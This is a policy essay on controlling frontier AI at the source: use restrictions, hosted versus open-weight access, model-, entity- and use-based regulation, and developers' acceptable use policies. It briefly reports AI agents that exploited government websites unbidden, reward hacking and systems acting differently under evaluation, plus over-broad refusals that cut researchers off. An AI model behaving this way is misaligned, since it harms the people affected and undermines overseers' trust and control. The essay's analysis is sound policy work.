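# Regulating powerful AI at the source by restricting its permitted uses

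## What it means to control AI at the source

Control at the source governs AI by acting on the company that develops or hosts a model, before or at the point where other people get access to it. Criminal law, by contrast, usually punishes the person who commits the offence, such as breaking into a computer, whatever tool that person used. Most proposals for control at the source concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Only a handful of companies can build one, so a rule that binds those companies affects a very large number of users at once. These proposals centre on use restrictions, which are rules on what people may do with a model.

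Use restrictions are hard to write because the same request can come from very different people. Suppose a user asks a frontier model to find exploitable flaws in the software that a hospital runs on. The user may well be a defender. Epic Systems, which held nearly 44 per cent of the American market for acute-care health records in 2025, searched its own product with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. It found ways an intruder could reach patient data undetected and paused some product development to install patches, according to Hook's *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* (2026). The security firm AISLE (2026) announced that its AI had found 38 vulnerabilities in OpenEMR, a free records system that more than 100,000 medical providers use. Google announced that its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw in a hospital program whose supplier it did not name,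 according to Bruce's *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (2026).

Attackers do the same work. In September 2026, suspected China-linked hackers directed AI agents at a medical-imaging program, and the agents found a previously unknown flaw and broke into a university's server, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). The requests in all these cases could have been worded in much the same way.

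### From the chip to the end user

Several parties could stop the hospital request before anyone acts on the answer, and the earliest of them never see the request. Developers train frontier models on large numbers of specialised chips, and a chip maker can refuse to sell to them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a stricter control, in which a chip runs at full capacity only while it has a valid cryptographic key. Each key unlocks a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new key from the issuer. A developer or a government could set up such a scheme. The issuer can stop a customer from computing, but can't tell whether the chip is being used to answer a question about hospital software or to write a poem.

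During training, a developer can try to keep a model from gaining an ability by choosing its data, or tune it to decline certain requests. Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, cites OpenAI's account of doing both for GPT-4. The company reduced the amount of erotic material in the training data and tuned the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. Hacking is harder to prevent this way because, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the abilities a model needs to write and debug code also help it find vulnerabilities. A developer that tried to train away the ability to find vulnerabilities would probably make the model worse at coding, the skill most customers pay for.

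Training produces the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its responses. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer can keep the weights on guarded servers or publish them, usually through a platform such as Hugging Face or GitHub. The platform then has some control too, because it can refuse to host the model or take it down, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

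If the developer keeps the weights, people use the model through a hosted service, which runs on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. This is the first point in the chain where someone other than the user can read the request about the hospital. The host can block the request, ask who sent it, or close the account. When a cloud company resells the model, its contract with the developer often restricts use too, but Klyman found it unclear how far these private agreements change the developer's published rules.

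A business customer may build a product on the hosted model that is much narrower than the model itself. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a chatbot that answers only questions about mathematics. The business inserts each user's question into a template, below a few sample exchanges in which the chatbot answers mathematical questions and declines one about an American election. It hopes the model will continue the pattern. Such a business often knows its users better than the developer does, but it can also remove its limits without telling the developer, who will notice only by monitoring the traffic.

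The end user decides what to do with an AI's answer. They can send a list of flaws in a records system to the supplier's security team or to a ransomware gang, and nobody who developed or provided the AI can take the list back.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters people can download and run on their own machines. Its developer gives up most of the ways a host can refuse uses of a model. Shevlane explains why by treating a model as both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that does work. A hosted service lets people use the tool without giving them the file, so the host can turn down individual requests, look for patterns of misuse, tighten the rules after a bad surprise and withdraw a capability. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026, withdrew it after a US export control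 directive three days later, and later restored it. It could not have withdrawn the model from people who had already downloaded the file.

A person who runs a downloaded model sends no requests to the developer and has no account for the developer to close. Training the model to refuse helps only a little, because the new owner can train it further until it stops refusing. The owner can also share the file. Shevlane doubts that partial disclosure solves this, citing Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Some users couldn't get it to work, but others found substitute code online and had a complete chatbot.

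Developers can protect a model on a customer's hardware, for example by encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key. Developers of self-driving cars may need such methods, since a car cannot rely on an internet connection. Shevlane considers these methods less secure than hosting, and they don't let the developer monitor what users do.

Hosting doesn't fully contain a model either. Thieves can steal the weights from a server, and a patient user can collect enough of the model's answers to train an imitation. The larger difficulty is that a host can refuse the hospital request but needs some rule for deciding when to refuse.

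### Forbidden lists, approved lists and two kinds of licence

A use restriction can either list forbidden uses and allow everything else, or list approved uses and refuse everything else. The choice matters most for uses that nobody foresaw. A forbidden list allows them until someone adds them to it, while an approved list blocks them until someone has reviewed them, which also delays many harmless uses.

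Forbidden lists are the common form today. Developers typically publish them as acceptable use policies, which bind users by contract. The hospital request shows how much the wording matters. A ban on generating malware does not clearly cover a request to find flaws, since the user has not asked for a malicious program. An approved list that included "security testing by the software's own supplier" would allow Epic's request but exclude an independent researcher who might have found the flaw first.

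The word "licence" causes confusion in this field because it has two meanings. A model licence is a set of private terms under which a developer lets others use or copy a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a study of the platforms that host models, describes such licences as common for newly released models. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) gives the example of OpenRAIL, a family of model licences that ban defamation, disinformation, medical advice and use by law enforcement. A government licence is official permission that a company needs to train, release or use a model. Anderljung and colleagues use the word in both senses. They discuss government licences for deploying frontier models, and possibly for developing them, and in a footnote they mention the Responsible AI License, a model licence.

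In practice, a model licence and a government licence differ in who has to act. If a user breaks a model licence, the developer must find that user, perhaps in a country whose courts will not help, and then pay for the lawsuit. Under a government licence, the company must satisfy an official before it goes ahead.

### How the idea developed, 2018 to 2022

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives an early description of the approach, which it calls central access licensing, in an appendix of questions for further research. Users would reach an AI capability at a central location, such as a group of secure data centres, and would accept terms and conditions, while the underlying code stayed private. The licence would be a private agreement between the provider and the user. Companies already sold image recognition this way. Brundage and colleagues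 thought that a provider could limit the speed of use, which might make some mass attacks uneconomic, and that explicit terms against malicious use would give it clear legal recourse.

They admitted they did not know whether a provider could tell a malicious use from an ordinary one, or whether the people it shut out would simply develop the technology themselves. Some workshop participants regarded the concentration of power in a few organisations as the biggest threat from AI, and central access does nothing to relieve that worry.

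The same appendix also proposes sharing especially hazardous capabilities, such as AI that lends itself to automated hacking, only with organisations that meet certain criteria, like having established security routines or agreeing to random inspection. In June 2026 Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement for Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A trusted partner is a vetted organisation that receives a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot use.

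OpenAI put central access into practice with the language model GPT-3. In June 2020 it opened an application programming interface through which other companies' software could send text to the model and receive text back. OpenAI gave three reasons for keeping the model's weights private: it wanted the revenue, the models were too large for most people to run, and nobody can adjust access to a published model that turns out to have harmful applications. In its announcement, as updated that September, it limited access to "approved customers and use cases". Before an application could go live, OpenAI reviewed how risky and open-ended it was, who would use it, and how the applicant planned to deal with misuse.

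In principle, OpenAI had a list of approved uses, but Shevlane records that in practice it sorted uses into three groups. It treated some as generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a passage, and ruled out others, such as spam. It judged the rest, including tools for writing social media posts, case by case.

By March 2021 more than 300 applications ran on GPT-3 and produced about 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). That November OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries and published a list of prohibited content, which included hate speech and malware. Production-scale applications still needed approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). OpenAI had moved part of the way from approving each use to prohibiting particular ones. It credited better safeguards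 for the change, and one of its executives told Axios that the rate of misuse had been very low, though that rate covers only the misuse OpenAI had identified. The number of developers may also have contributed, since a company cannot easily interview tens of thousands of them about their plans.

In January 2022, Shevlane gave the practice its current name, structured access, which means letting people use a model through a controlled service without giving them the model itself. Earlier debate about responsible publication had mostly been about which information a developer should release. Shevlane argued that the better question was how to arrange access, and paired controls on use with controls on modification and copying. Shevlane also addressed the worry about concentrated power, arguing that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no say over how others do, so wide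 distribution is not collective control. Governments or independent civil society bodies could set the terms of access instead of the developer.

### Who writes the rules, and what they would need to know

The developer, a standards body or the state could write use restrictions. Anderljung and colleagues think all three have a part, with industry self-regulation first and government intervention to follow. People still dispute whether the law should target developers, models or uses.

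A developer decides whether to allow a particular user's request when it arrives. It would need to know whether the user has the owner's permission to test the software, whether the target is a laboratory copy or a system that patients depend on, and where the results will go. It has only the text of the request, the account details and the history of earlier requests. An attacker can write "I am authorised to test this system" as easily as a hospital's engineer can.

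A standards body, which brings companies and other interested parties together to agree on technical or management rules, would never see the request. It would need evidence about which proofs of identity and permission separate defenders from attackers in general, and how many honest testers each check turns away. It would also have to decide what users should do with a flaw the model finds. It could borrow from the security profession, where researchers usually tell the affected supplier first and allow time for a patch before they publish.

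The state would need to know whether the model gives attackers anything they cannot get elsewhere, and whether defenders can repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Anderljung and colleagues thought in 2023 that automated discovery of vulnerabilities could end up helping defence more than offence, provided defenders fixed flaws before attackers exploited them. Hospitals are badly placed to do that. They cannot shut down a system for an hour to install an update, as a bank can, the computer scientist Rahul Gomes told Wisconsin Public Radio in Hook's report, and a flaw in a platform as widespread as Epic's could expose many hospitals at once. The maintainers of the medical-imaging program corrected its source code on 19 October 2026, but a month later users still had no fixed version to install.

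In that case, The Hacker News reported, Amazon reconstructed the break-in after it came across the hackers' control panel on the open internet without a password. Governments might be expected to know more than companies about who is attacking whom.

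## Whether to regulate the developer, the model or the use

Any law on AI needs a trigger, the fact that brings someone under its rules. Model-based and entity-based regulation both act at the source by placing duties on the developer. In model-based regulation, the trigger is a property of the model, such as the amount of computation used to train it. In entity-based regulation, it is a fact about the company, such as how much it spends on research. Use-based regulation applies mainly to whoever uses AI for a particular purpose, such as choosing whom to hire.

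### The case for acting at the source

The case rests on four claims. One is that few companies can build a frontier model, while almost anyone can use one. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of creating the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars. Running a finished model cost far less, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that these companies can do frontier training runs only once or twice a year. A regulator could track that many projects, but not every user.

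This advantage fades with time. In February 2023, Meta shared its language model LLaMA only with approved researchers, but within a week people had posted the weights online in breach of its terms. Anderljung and colleagues found that even when a developer keeps its model on its own servers, others commonly reproduce or improve on the results within one to two years.

Frontier models are also general-purpose, and users can extend what they do, so nobody can list in advance all the settings in which they might be dangerous. Users found that language models solve more problems when told to reason step by step, and customers can train a model further on their own data or connect it to new tools. Many AI laws apply only in sensitive settings such as policing and infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues consider such laws useful but insufficient, because criminals and hostile governments can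 get the same capabilities without working in a regulated sector.

Unpredictability is also a problem for regulators who test models before release. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) asks how anyone could predict what an AI system will do with a tool that did not exist when the system was certified, and recommends continuous evaluation in the real world. Anderljung and colleagues also want developers to keep monitoring their models after release. Unpredictability is a better argument for that continuing duty than for a single test.

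The third claim is that some harms would be too fast or too large for punishment afterwards to do much good. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, writes that AI arguably strains traditional liability, and that American and European lawmakers have turned to risk regulation instead. A fine deters only people whom the authorities can find and who have something to lose, and few attackers could pay for the damage if they shut down hospitals across a country. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, want frontier developers to carry the burden of proof by showing that their plans keep the risks within acceptable limits, as companies already do in aviation and medical devices.

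The strength of this argument depends on how likely such disasters are. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the models then in use did not appear to have capabilities that dangerous. The 2026 break-in through medical-imaging software shows that AI agents can now do substantial work for attackers, but ordinary law already makes a break-in at one university a crime.

Finally, developers know most about their models and can do most to change them. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI regulation, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out that developers control training, so they can respond to dangerous capabilities in ways their customers cannot. They also make what they call a more speculative argument that if much of the economy comes to run on a few companies' models, one fault could cause failures in many places at once. Governments regulate the largest banks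 directly for a similar reason.

However, a developer that knows its model may not know its customers' situations. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a developer can document known biases in its training data but probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank using the model in Frankfurt and one in London.

### The case for regulating uses

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), a direct reply to Anderljung and colleagues, argues that a model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns other numbers, and that it can do no harm until someone connects it to a system that acts on the world. It also argues that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can make such a tool impossible to misuse. The law usually punishes the person who misuses a tool, not its maker. a16z, a venture capital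 firm that invests in AI companies, gives the example of a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks another person with one, but legislators do not write separate rules for making hammers.

Howard would regulate high-risk applications of AI, such as those in medicine, and make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Some connections would need safety checks in advance. He would also protect the places where someone could turn an AI's answer into physical harm. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing all such printers would be a big job, but he thinks it would be much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

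Much of the necessary law may already exist. An essay in Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which governs how AI tools handle patient data even though Congress passed it before algorithms were common in healthcare. Neely (2026) likewise argues in *AI regulation* that existing law on computer misuse, negligence and disclosure applies if an AI agent reads material it had no right to read and the company that sold it does not disclose this.

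The main advantage of judging uses is that a court can look at what someone did and to whom. Anderljung and colleagues concede that the harmfulness of a model's action may depend almost entirely on context that is not visible during development. For example, someone can use an image model to alter a photograph of a consenting friend for an art project, or to alter a photograph of a stranger to harass them.

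Governments can usually regulate both a product and its use. Ritchie and colleagues point out that drug companies must show that a medicine is safe enough before they sell it, doctors must prescribe it appropriately, and patients may not resell it. Aviation law similarly covers the manufacturer, the airline and the pilot.

Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful also depends on what counts as use. A developer that tests an agent on its own network is using it, perhaps months before any customer does. To be consistent, a use-based law would have to cover such testing inside the developer's laboratory.

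Regulating AI by its use can leave gaps, as Britain's experience shows. Its Conservative governments told existing regulators to govern the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired a House of Lords committee on AI, complained that this left AI development unregulated wherever no regulator was responsible for it. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but had not passed them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote.

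### The case for regulating the company

A law that applies to particular models has to define which ones it covers. Lawmakers have mostly defined them by the amount of computation used in training, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act, and it was 10²⁶ in President Biden's executive order on AI.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think training compute is already failing as a measure of which models to regulate. SB 1047, a Californian bill, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it spends more computation reasoning about a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and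 mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

Training computation is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and lawmakers must decide whether to count the extra computation. A law could instead apply to any model with certain dangerous abilities, but a developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for those abilities.

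Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company. In their illustrative wording, a covered developer is one that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. Their model is banking, where it makes sense for regulators to supervise the whole company because a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs can sensibly be approved one at a time because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does after shipping it.

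A law of this kind can cover dangers that are not properties of any model. For example, a developer may fail to vet an employee who later sabotages its safety systems, or guard an important algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it. Legislators would also not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company could report regularly on the dangerous capabilities it had found in any of its systems. That would avoid some of the problems described in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), which finds that unclear boundaries between a model and the system built around it lead to misallocated duties and gaps in enforcement.

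A developer might try to split its spending among several companies to stay below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat related companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer for what to do if companies well behind the frontier one day offer models that help people make biological weapons. They also leave open what covered companies must do, and the threshold won't protect anyone until lawmakers decide that. The duties could range from publishing information to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power plants.

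### A hospital, a job applicant and an agent nobody instructed

The three approaches give different results when a user asks a frontier model to find flaws in hospital software. Use-based law can punish a break-in and require the hospital to protect patient data, but it can do little about attackers abroad, such as the suspected China-linked group behind the medical-imaging attack. Model-based law could make the developer measure a model's hacking ability before release and add safeguards. But the model that helps Epic secure its records system could also help an intruder, so testing cannot determine which requests it should answer. Entity-based law could require a large developer to vet its users and monitor all its services for attacks, though it would not cover a small company with a capable enough model.

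Use-based law works best when an employer's AI tool ranks job applicants and marks down qualified women, because the employer knows who applied and whom it rejected, and a regulator can compare the results for men and women. Rules for frontier AI would probably not cover the tool. A program that only ranks applicants may need a tiny fraction of the computation that goes into a frontier model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan leave such narrow systems out of their proposal. If the employer had built the tool on a frontier model, the developer could have warned the employer about known biases, but would not have known which applicants were qualified.

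However, use-based laws on hiring can easily cover too much. HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a person's access to jobs or to services such as banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. That is a serious flaw, but legislators could fix it with a narrower definition that covers ranking applicants and leaves out advertising.

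An AI agent may also cause harm that nobody asked for. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that some of its agents had illegally exploited flaws in government websites. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, cite this as evidence that developers cannot ensure that AI acts as people intend. They consider a guarantee about the technology practically impossible, so they conclude that governments should regulate the use and consequences of AI, with companies monitoring themselves.

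Their approach makes sense for a business that gives an agent access to its bank account. It works less well if the agent deceives the business, or causes harm inside the developer's own network before it has any customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that such tendencies arise during training and that users can do little to detect them. Bengio and colleagues explain one way these tendencies can arise. Developers train AI systems by scoring their behaviour, but the score usually fails to capture everything the developers want, so a system may learn to do what the score literally rewards.

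A model-based law that relied on tests before release could also miss this behaviour, because advanced systems might behave differently when someone is evaluating them, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Entity-based law fits best because it can cover what a developer does with its models internally, whether or not it plans to release them. A regulator would still have to find out what happened. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain.

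### Power in the hands of a few firms, or of the state

Howard objects to control at the source mainly because it concentrates power. If the public can use a model only through a restricted service, the people who hold the complete model have an enormous advantage. They can study and modify it, and use it to build the next one faster than competitors can. A company whose model handles most of what people read and write could also influence what they believe. Outsiders would have strong reasons to steal the model, or to seek jobs that gave them access to it. Howard thinks government licences would make matters worse, because an unelected board would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world.

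The state could also misuse its position. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* imagines parents starting to teach their children at home with AI, which threatens the jobs of public school staff. Teachers' unions, which are among the most powerful political groups in most American states, would then have a reason to pressure the agency that regulates the models. AI companies have political influence too. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) says that they and their supporters spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2026 American elections, and accuses the Trump administration of siding with the industry.

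Supporters of control at the source accept part of this objection. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that regulation can strengthen established companies and that inexpert regulators may end up serving the industry. They suggest precautions such as consulting a wide range of interest groups and making officials wait before taking jobs at companies they have regulated. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold would exempt start-ups. Ritchie and colleagues observe that few companies have the resources to compete with the leading developers in any case, and treat this as a reason to supervise those developers. They also expect competition to pass on most of AI's economic value to its users, though cheap services would not give users a say in the rules.

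Howard also argues that control at the source would fail, which partly undercuts his warning about concentrated power. He estimated in 2023 that an outsider could train a powerful model for about $100 million, when even the smallest company on the Fortune Global 2000 list had $7 billion in annual revenue. If so many companies could afford their own models, the leading developers would not have exclusive power for long. But costs have since risen. By 2024, Bengio and colleagues described frontier models as trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. Higher costs make it harder for outsiders to catch up, so the concentration of power is more worrying.

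Howard's remedy is to publish powerful models openly, because most people are well-meaning and could use them to find and counter threats. Hospitals would struggle to benefit because they are slow to install updates.

His objection is weaker against rules that require a developer to test its models or protect them from theft, because those rules do not limit what customers may do. Use restrictions limit customers and also require the developer to decide who has broken them.

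### A rule about use that the developer enforces

Restricting uses at the source combines the use-based and developer-based approaches. The rule is about use, for example a ban on breaking into computers without permission, but the developer enforces it by refusing requests or closing accounts. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) gives a reason to combine them. It argues that in most of the scenarios that worry people, the danger comes from particular capabilities and the conditions of access to them, not from the existence of a model. A developer that sets those conditions can help Epic and turn away an intruder, if it can tell them apart.

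That is much harder for a developer than for a court. A court hears evidence from both sides after the event, while a developer often has to decide within seconds. *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice* (2026) describes how Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model when it first released Fable 5. Anthropic accepted that these safeguards were too broad so that it could release the new model sooner. It later narrowed them, but in the meantime legitimate researchers lost access to the new model's strongest capabilities in fields where they could have been valuable.

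Lawmakers who want developers to enforce such rules must also decide which uses a developer should be responsible for. If a law covers only a system's intended uses, the developer of a general-purpose model can say it had no particular use in mind. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, recommends that laws also cover uses a developer could reasonably expect. A company that sells a model for coding can expect some customers to look for flaws in other people's software, so this wording would cover the hospital request, though the company would still have to decide whether to answer it.

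## Acceptable use policies and model licences

Before a developer can refuse a use, it has to write down what it refuses and get its users to agree, usually through an acceptable use policy. Such policies are older than AI. Public libraries have them for their computers, and some have added policies for their 3D printers that forbid printing untraceable guns.

### How a list becomes binding

On a hosted service, the acceptable use policy binds users through the terms of service. People accept these when they open an account, and most American courts treat using a website as acceptance if the site displays its terms clearly enough. The terms also let the developer penalise a user who breaks them, for example by limiting requests or closing the account. For a downloadable model, the policy can be part of the model licence. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers in 2024 and found 15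 in general terms of service, ten in separate documents and five in model licences. A separate document binds users only if the terms or the licence refer to it.

Resellers and large customers often sign separate contracts with the developer. A weapons manufacturer could negotiate one that lets it use a model for weapons work even though the published policy forbids this. Regulators and the public would then believe that the developer forbade a use it was selling. A developer can also change the published policy to suit a customer. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a line that forbade "military and warfare" uses, which made partnerships with armed forces easier.

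Resellers also have to deal with a different list from each developer. When Klyman studied the market, Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, including Amazon itself. Klyman compared their policies on 127 possible prohibitions and found that Anthropic's matched each of the others on fewer than 60 per cent. Amazon could enforce every list separately, or apply the strictest rule on each subject to all the models. Klyman found little evidence that resellers were using the available filtering tools to enforce developers' lists.

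People sometimes confuse acceptable use policies with model cards, which developers publish alongside models to describe the models' intended uses and limitations. A model card is not a contract. For example, Databricks' card for the language model MPT-30B warned against using it to interact with people without further safeguards. But the company released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict how the model is used, so a business that ignored the card would not have broken any agreement.

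Developers also write rules for the model's own behaviour, which they apply by training the model to refuse some requests or by filtering its answers. These rules can be stricter or looser than the rules for users. Many developers train their models to be polite, for example, but let users generate rude text. Conversely, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) found that models did not refuse requests for medical, legal or financial advice, even though their developers' terms restricted it. A user who relied on the model to enforce the terms would have concluded that such advice was allowed.

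### What 30 developers forbade in April 2024

Klyman's study describes the policies of April 2024, when Anthropic's flagship was Claude 3 and OpenAI's was GPT-4. Of the 30 developers, 19 were American, three were Chinese, and 12 published the weights of their flagship models. Klyman looked for each developer's policies first in the terms of service, then in the flagship model's licence, and then in any document that either made binding.

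Klyman used inductive coding, which meant reading the policies line by line and adding each new forbidden use to a master list rather than starting from an existing list of harms. Klyman then reread every policy and checked it against the finished list. This produced a grid of 30 developers by 127 forbidden uses, with a 1 where a policy explicitly named the use and a 0 where it did not.

| Forbidden use | Policies that named it, out of 30 |
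|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment and abuse | 26 |
| Training AI on the model's outputs, or building a competing service | 22 |
| Violating privacy | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Child sexual abuse material and other harm to children | 21 |
| Political content, such as campaigning | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Content that promotes eating disorders | 4 |

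More developers named disinformation than child sexual abuse material. Klyman suggests that some of them may have been responding to political and reputational risk more than to harm or legal liability. That may be true, but the numbers are weak evidence for it, because all 30 policies also forbade content that violates the law. The nine that did not mention child sexual abuse material therefore forbade it anyway, whereas disinformation is often legal, so a developer that wants to forbid it has to say so. A third as many developers forbade weapons as forbade customers to compete with them. This low figure is harder to explain in the same way, because much weapons work is legal and a general ban on breaking the law does not cover it.

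Anthropic listed the largest number of forbidden uses, 69, followed by Cohere and OpenAI with 46 each. The Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models in the United Arab Emirates, listed six. On average, developers that published their weights listed slightly more forbidden uses (24.5) than developers that kept them private (20). Klyman gives several possible reasons. Many open developers reuse a standard licence that comes with a long list, and the average excludes those with no policy. Open developers also cannot enforce the list against most individual users, so a longer one may have few drawbacks for them.

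Developers disclosed little about how they enforced their policies. Stanford's 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index examined ten leading developers and found that all of them published their rules on use. Klyman reports that only three disclosed how they enforced these rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. A separate study of seven major developers found that none had a comprehensive exemption for researchers. A researcher who tests whether a model will help attack a hospital, in order to warn the developer, could therefore lose their account. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection.

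### Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek

The lists differ most over activities that are legal. In the first half of 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI both forbade users to produce material for political campaigns. Google, Amazon and Meta had no such ban, so a campaign manager who wanted a model to write leaflets could choose a different supplier. All nine developers that restricted political content were start-ups.

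Rules on professional advice differ in whether they allow it after expert review. OpenAI forbade tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional had reviewed it and the recipient knew that AI had helped. In high-risk fields, Anthropic likewise required a professional to review advice that directly affected people before anyone passed it on. Under both policies, a hospital could use the model to draft a treatment plan for a doctor to check, but could not send the patient an unchecked draft. The OpenRAIL licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, has a much broader rule. It forbids medical advice and the interpretation of medical results, with no stated exception for professional review. Henderson and Lemley think widespread blanket bans on medical diagnosis could do social harm.

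The Chinese state partly decides what developers' acceptable use policies prohibit, while in Europe and America the companies decide. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Baidu used the same language to forbid users to generate content that endangered national security, subverted state power or undermined national unity. Both drew on official guidance from February 2024, which specified 31 risks that developers of generative AI had to address in their prohibitions. Chinese rules had already required providers to act against illegal use by warning, restricting or suspending users. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models, but it does not require them to forbid any particular use or to enforce their policies.

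None of the three American lists would determine whether to allow the request to find flaws in hospital software. Google forbade users to facilitate illegal or malicious activities, OpenAI told them to comply with the law, and Anthropic told them not to compromise anyone's privacy. These rules are sensibly worded, but the developer still has to find out who is asking, because an intruder's test would break all of them and a test authorised by the hospital would break none.

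Users also cannot count on the terms staying the same. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 AI products, collected between January and May 2025. In 83 of them, one party could change the terms without the other's consent, and 76 expressly gave that power to the provider alone. More than half allowed changes without meaningful notice. Some providers promised only to update the date at the top of the page.

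### Whether a court would enforce the list

A developer that hosts its own model can usually enforce its use restrictions without going to court. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer who had used its model to build a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, an American presidential candidate, and talked to potential voters. Courts matter more when closing an account would not help because the user has downloaded the model or has already caused the harm.

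Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, think a developer that sued would find it hard to win in the American courts. Their argument starts from copyright, which gives an ordinary software licence its power. Copying someone's program without permission is infringement, so the owner can grant permission on conditions and sue people who copy the program without meeting them, even people it has never dealt with. If the developer has no copyright in a model, it has no such permission to withhold.

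The developer probably has no copyright in the model's outputs. The US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author, and it does not regard typing a prompt as enough. If a human did contribute something creative, it was the user. Many developers also assign any rights in the output to their users.

Whether copyright protects the weights is harder to decide. Engineers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. The numbers are also purely functional, since they determine how a computer turns an input into an output, and American copyright does not protect a method of operation. A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, although people cannot easily read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote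 the weights.

A developer might try to get around this by claiming rights in the training data, but it took most of that data from other people's websites. It could also argue that the weights contain copies of protected works that it does own, but this could weaken its defence against authors who are suing it on the grounds that its models contain copies of their works. The software that runs the weights is probably protected by copyright, but users can easily swap it for another program.

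Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, and so must show that the user agreed to one. The official download pages for Meta's Llama models and for Stable Diffusion make people click to accept the terms. But others repost these models, sometimes with the terms altered or missing. Henderson and Lemley point to a third-party site that let people use Stable Diffusion without showing them any terms.

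Even a valid contract may be unenforceable in the United States because of pre-emption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. State law governs contracts, and the federal Copyright Act overrides any state-law right equivalent to copyright. This can apply even to material that copyright does not protect. Otherwise a company could use a contract to restrict material that Congress deliberately left free for everyone to use.

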